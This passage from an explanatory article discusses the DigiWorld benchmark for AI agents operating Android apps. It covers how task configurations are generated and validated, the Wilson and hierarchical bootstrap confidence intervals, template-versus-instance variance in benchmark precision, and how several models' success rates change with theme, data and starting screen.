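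D'Oro and colleagues conclude that pass@k is the wrong measure for agents that operate apps. A programmer can test several generated versions of a program and keep one that works, but an agent that pays the wrong person on its first attempt has already sent the money. The chance that a single attempt succeeds therefore matters most to the user.

They also conclude that fixed benchmarks largely measure whether the agent knows the right sequence of actions. That goes too far, because Claude had to find those sequences by looking at the screen, while the script received recordings of the exact test tasks. The experiment shows how much a leaked recording would help, but not that any model has used one. OSWorld scores have since risen, and *cua-speedrun* (2026) reports 90.8% for GPT-6 Astra on a representative set of the benchmark's tasks. The replay experiment can't show how much of that progress,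 if any, came from familiarity with the tasks.

### Multiplying the templates

DigiWorld has 15 Android apps, which the researchers built themselves, for activities such as banking, shopping, messaging and booking flights. The 387 task templates (*scenarios* in the paper) include 83 that combine several steps. A *configuration* is a template with one choice for each of four things:

| What varies | Approximate number of choices | Example |
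|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 11 per template | Send $50 to Alice, or $200 to Bob |
| Data profile | 10 per app | 3 contacts, or 50 |
| Theme | 10 per app | Light colors, or dark |
| Starting screen | 10 per app | Home, or settings |

Multiplying these rounded numbers gives about 4.3 million combinations. D'Oro and colleagues count more than 3.2 million valid configurations, or over 8,000 per template. Most differ only in how the app looks or where it opens. Without the themes and starting screens, the 387 templates would give roughly 32,000 combinations of a request and a data profile.

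AndroidWorld varies its parameters and the associated records, but it doesn't vary themes or starting screens independently. When a script replays recorded taps in DigiWorld, they often land on the wrong item or on nothing. The script's few successes came from simple tasks such as logging out, where the button is always in the same place.

This variation prevents blind replay, but a model could still learn the procedure for a template and apply it to every configuration, as the fixed workflows did in AppWorld.

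### Checking the configurations

Broken tasks can look like failures by the agent. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) found that seven of the recorded failures (4.7%) came from broken tasks, including an OSWorld task that nobody could complete. People can't check each of DigiWorld's millions of configurations, so it uses programs to check them before any agent takes the test.

Suppose the request is to send $200 to Bob. These four data profiles are invented:

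| Balance | Is Bob a contact? | Past payments | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| $900 | yes | none | keep |
| $150 | yes | none | reject, because the balance is too low |
| $900 | no | none | reject, because there is nobody to pay |
| $900 | yes | $200 to Bob | reject if the checker would count the old payment |

The programs check three properties:

- **Coherence.** Many tasks need extra records, and these have to match the rest of the data. A smart-home task might need a lamp in one of the user's rooms. The designer writes a placeholder, such as `first_room_id`, and the program replaces it with the ID of a room that exists in the chosen profile. Other placeholders put a new transaction in the middle of the account's history, or choose an amount smaller than the balance.
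- **Feasibility.** Each template has rules about the data it needs, such as a minimum number of records, a sufficient balance or a free space in a list with limited room. The program also adds rules of its own. If a placeholder refers to a room, for example, the profile must contain at least one room.
- **Not already solved.** The program runs the task's checker on the initial state and rejects the configuration if it passes.

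The feasibility check depends on designers having thought of the right rules. DigiWorld doesn't run a solution on each configuration (the section on AndroidWorld was wrong about this), so a configuration could satisfy every rule and still be impossible, perhaps because a dark theme hides a button. *SCOPER* (Wei, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter test for its 870 household tasks in simulated homes. It keeps a task only if a program with full access to the simulator can complete it using the same set of actions as agents. Running such a test on 3.2 million configurations would take much more computation, but DigiWorld could run it on a random sample. If solutions succeeded on all 300 of 300 randomly chosen configurations, the share of impossible ones would probably be below 1%.

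### The agent that does nothing

A task that is already solved at the start inflates every agent's score. One task in *OpenGameEval* (Turkel, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the game company Roblox, was to fix a hard-coded price in a game's shop. The researchers ran the checks on an agent that did nothing, and it passed every time because the setup program had never put the faulty price into the game. They withdrew the task.

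DigiWorld's third check would catch a mistake like this automatically. But a task that an idle agent passes can still be useful. The idle agent also passed five of the 113 tasks that Turkel and colleagues kept, including four of the 84 in the main set. On three of those four, real models failed 9 to 22% of attempts because they broke something that already worked. All 13 models passed the fourth on every attempt, so it doesn't help tell them apart.

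Sometimes the right action is to change nothing. In one τ-bench task, a customer asks to cancel a flight and get a refund, and the agent should refuse if the ticket is nonrefundable. The checker only tests whether the database is unchanged, so an agent that does nothing passes. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that such an agent scores 38% on τ-bench's airline tasks and 6% on its retail tasks. These tasks are worth keeping because the benchmark couldn't otherwise detect agents that give refunds too freely, but it would be better if they also required the agent to tell the customer why it can't give a refund.

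### Three successes in three runs

DigiWorld's scores come from runs that either pass or fail. If an agent passes all three of its runs on a configuration, its measured success rate *p* is 100%, but three runs are weak evidence of perfection. The usual 95% confidence interval for *n* runs is:

```
p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)
```

When *p* is 0 or 1, the part under the square root is zero, so the interval runs from 100% to 100%. The *Wilson interval* avoids this. It includes every possible success rate for which the observed result would be within 1.96 standard errors, and it calculates the standard error from that possible rate, not from the observed one. With *z* = 1.96, the result is:

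```
center = (p + z²/(2n)) / (1 + z²/n)
margin = z/(1 + z²/n) × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))
```

For three successes in three runs:

```
center   = (1 + 0.640) / (1 + 1.281)    = 0.719
margin   = 1.96/2.281 × √(0 + 0.1067)   = 0.281
interval = 0.719 ± 0.281                = 44% to 100%
```

The agent's true success rate could plausibly be as low as 44%. Twenty successes in 20 runs would raise the lower limit to 84%.

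In a simulation by D'Oro and colleagues, the usual interval contained the true success rate only 25% of the time with three runs, while the Wilson interval did so about 95% of the time. The 25% figure depends on the simulated success rates, which would make about a quarter of the configurations produce a mixture of passes and failures. In the actual DigiWorld results, about 68% of configurations had no successes and 32% had no failures, so almost none had a mixture. If most true rates are very close to 0 or 100%, the usual interval is less misleading than the simulation suggests. The Wilson interval is still safer, because three runs aren't enough to establish that a particular configuration's true rate is that extreme.

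### More templates or more instances

A confidence interval for one configuration doesn't show how precisely the whole benchmark measures an agent. That depends on two kinds of variation. Let σ_T be the standard deviation of an agent's true success rates on different templates, and σ_I the standard deviation of its results on different instances of one template. If the benchmark has *T* templates with *m* instances each, and the agent attempts each instance once, the variance of its average score is:

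```
variance = σ_T²/T + σ_I²/(T × m)
```

Extra instances shrink only the second term. Extra templates shrink both. For example, let σ_T = 0.3 and σ_I = 0.4. With 20 templates and five instances of each:

```
variance       = 0.09/20 + 0.16/100 = 0.0061
standard error = √0.0061            = 7.8 points
```

| Templates | Instances of each | Total instances | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
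| 20 | 5 | 100 | 7.8 |
| 20 | 500 | 10,000 | 6.7 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 5.0 |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 2.5 |

Running 100 times as many instances of the same 20 templates barely helps. Spreading the original 100 instances over 100 templates helps more and requires no extra runs, although someone has to write 80 more templates.

Differences between templates can matter even more in real benchmarks than in this example. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, repeatedly drew sets of 100 GSM-Symbolic questions and scored a small mathematics model on them. The scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the questions came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from ten templates with ten questions each. Differences between templates accounted for about three quarters of the variation in the model's results, compared with 36% in the example above.

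That share, called the *intraclass correlation* (ρ), gives a quick correction. An interval that treats all the questions as independent should be wider by a factor of:

```
√(1 + (m − 1) × ρ)
```

With ten questions per template and ρ = 0.74, the factor is about 2.8. Without the correction, the 95% intervals in Qiu's ten-template test contained the true score only about half the time. The correction requires ρ, but ten templates are too few to estimate it well. Qiu estimated it from a separate group of templates based on 15 other questions, which raised coverage to at least 93%.

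Clustering isn't always this severe. SWE-bench Verified takes its 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects, but for a typical system, the project explains only about 3% of the variation in results. Drawing 40 tasks from two projects instead of the whole set raised the standard deviation only from 7.1 to 9.0 points.

*Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (Enevoldsen, Smart and colleagues, 2026) translated 100 GSM-Symbolic templates into 14 other languages and found the same pattern as Qiu. With 20 instances of each template, σ_T²/T made up 93% of the variance. A model's score in one language had a standard error of 2.3 points. Adding instances could reduce that error by at most 3.4%, and halving it would take about 400 templates.

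Ranking the models took far fewer templates. Ten were enough to put them in nearly the same order as all 100 (a correlation of 0.96), because every model faces the same easy and hard templates. But those models differed widely in size and ability, so ten templates wouldn't reliably distinguish two models of similar ability.

Repeating the same task also has limits, because extra runs can't reduce the variation that comes from differences between tasks. On the code benchmark in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026), those differences accounted for 59 to 95% of the variation in models' results.

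### The hierarchical bootstrap

DigiWorld has more levels than the formula above. Each app has templates, each template has configurations, and each configuration can have several runs. D'Oro and colleagues estimate the uncertainty with a *bootstrap*, which imitates repeating the experiment by drawing new samples from the results already collected. If an app had three templates with scores of 90%, 50% and 10%, one draw might pick the first template twice and the last one once, for an average of 63%. A *hierarchical* bootstrap makes such draws at several levels:

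```
repeat 1,000 times:
    for each of the 15 apps:
        draw templates from that app, with repeats allowed
        for each template, draw parameters, data profiles,
            themes and starting screens in the same way
        for each configuration, draw from its runs
        average the results to get the app's score
    average the 15 app scores
the middle 95% of the 1,000 averages is the confidence interval
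```

As in the mixed model for GSM-Symbolic, 20 instances of one template no longer count as 20 independent pieces of evidence. Wilson intervals describe single configurations and are not used in this calculation.

The apps are fixed, so all 15 appear exactly once in every repetition. D'Oro and colleagues fixed them because they had chosen the apps deliberately, not at random. The interval therefore covers how the agent might do on similar templates and configurations in the same 15 apps, but not how it would do on a new app. Each app also has equal weight, however many templates it has. The shopping app has 58 templates and the music app has 14, so a music template counts about four times as much as a shopping one.

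Other benchmarks fix different levels. *AstroMemBench* (2026), a test of memory systems for spacecraft agents, has 140 templates with 16 instances each. Its bootstrap keeps all 140 templates and redraws only the instances, which usually gives a narrower interval than redrawing the templates too. The interval is correct for performance on these 140 kinds of task, but too narrow for spacecraft tasks in general. Benchmark reports should state which levels they hold fixed, because two 95% intervals can account for different sources of variation.

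D'Oro and colleagues tested their method on simulated results from 15 apps, with eight templates per app, 27 configurations per template and three runs per configuration. They repeated the simulation 200 times and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true score:

| What the bootstrap redraws | Coverage of the "95%" interval |
|---|---|
| Runs only | 17% |
| Runs and configurations | 56% |
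| Runs, configurations and templates | 95% |

The formula from the previous section explains most of this. The simulated templates had a standard deviation of 25 points within each app, based on the real results. With 120 templates, that adds 25/√120 ≈ 2.3 points to the standard error. The 9,720 runs would add at most about half a point if they were independent, so a bootstrap that redraws only the runs misses nearly all of the uncertainty.

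The full method can also make intervals too wide. In another simulation, with smaller differences between templates, its 95% intervals contained the true score every time. One likely reason is that a template's measured score already includes random variation from its runs, so redrawing the runs as well counts some of that variation twice.

With few templates, a bootstrap tends to have the opposite problem, and its intervals miss the true score too often. When Qiu redrew whole templates from sets of ten, the 95% intervals covered the true score 85% of the time. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of data-analysis agents, found 91 to 92% coverage with 12 to 15 groups of related results, and 93 to 95% with an interval based on the *t* distribution, which allows for small samples. This matters less for DigiWorld's overall score, which draws on 387 templates, than for its scores on single apps, two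 of which have only 14 templates.

### Model results by axis of variation

D'Oro and colleagues tested three models in April 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 45.7%. Gemini 3 Pro scored close to that, with a widely overlapping confidence interval, and GPT-5.4 scored clearly lower.

DigiWorld measures the effect of each kind of variation by comparing pairs of configurations that differ in only that respect. For example, a pair might have the same request, data and starting screen but different themes. It then averages the absolute difference in success rate across the pairs. The table shows the results for Claude, in percentage points.

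| What changed | Average over the apps | Least affected app | Most affected app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 18.6 | 8.3 (auction) | 34.6 (video) |
| Data profile | 17.1 | 7.3 (QwikShop) | 30.0 (video) |
| Theme | 16.1 | 5.1 (QwikShop) | 30.8 (video) |
| Starting screen | 14.4 | 6.1 (QwikShop) | 24.6 (transit) |

Across the three models, the averages ranged from 9 to 21 points. In *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, a conference talk about the work, D'Oro (2026) says that a good model should perform about equally well when only the theme or starting screen changes, but that most frontier models don't.

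The figures are weaker evidence than they appear, because chance also produces differences. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of success on each of two configurations and attempts each one three times. Its two measured success rates will differ by about 15 points on average, which is about as large as the effect of changing the theme. The paper's appendix attributes almost all of the observed variation between configurations of the same template to chance, and estimates the true standard deviation at only about five points.

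The number of runs is also unclear. The main text gives 20 per configuration, the appendix refers to three, and the cost estimate of 7,740 runs per model works out to 20 per template. With 20 runs per configuration, chance would produce smaller differences than with three. The researchers could measure the differences due to chance by splitting repeated runs of the same configuration into two groups and comparing them in the same way. Any difference beyond that baseline would be a real effect of the theme or screen.

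The order of the averages is more informative, provided chance affects all four about equally. Changing the request or the data seems to affect Claude somewhat more than changing the starting screen. But even this is uncertain, because the paper gives no confidence intervals for the averages.

D'Oro and colleagues also estimated the loss in success rate from relying on overconfident intervals to choose between Claude and Gemini for each app. On three apps, the usual intervals indicated a winner when the hierarchical bootstrap didn't. By their calculation, withholding judgment on those apps reduces the expected loss in success rate from 9.8% to 6.0%. This assumes that withholding judgment causes no loss, but the person still has to pick a model or pay for more runs.

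### What a new app or a new axis requires

Adding an app to DigiWorld is a large job because someone has to build the app with its own database, themes and starting screens, then write the templates, the feasibility rules and the queries that check the result. For 237 of the 387 templates, the queries compare the app's data before and after the run. The other 150 are requests for information, so the program computes the answer from the database and compares it with the agent's reply, allowing for different ways of writing dates and numbers.

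Adding a data profile to an existing app takes much less work than building a new app. The checks determine which requests the profile can support, and it then combines with every theme and starting screen. An eleventh profile for every app would add roughly 10% to the number of configurations, or about 320,000. Since profiles, themes and instances are all software, D'Oro suggests using coding agents to produce more of them and automatic checks to reject combinations that don't work.

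This would make the benchmark harder to memorize but would improve the score's precision only slightly. The researchers estimate that true success rates vary about five times as much between templates in the same app as between configurations of the same template. For someone with time to add either ten themes or ten good templates, the templates are usually the better choice.
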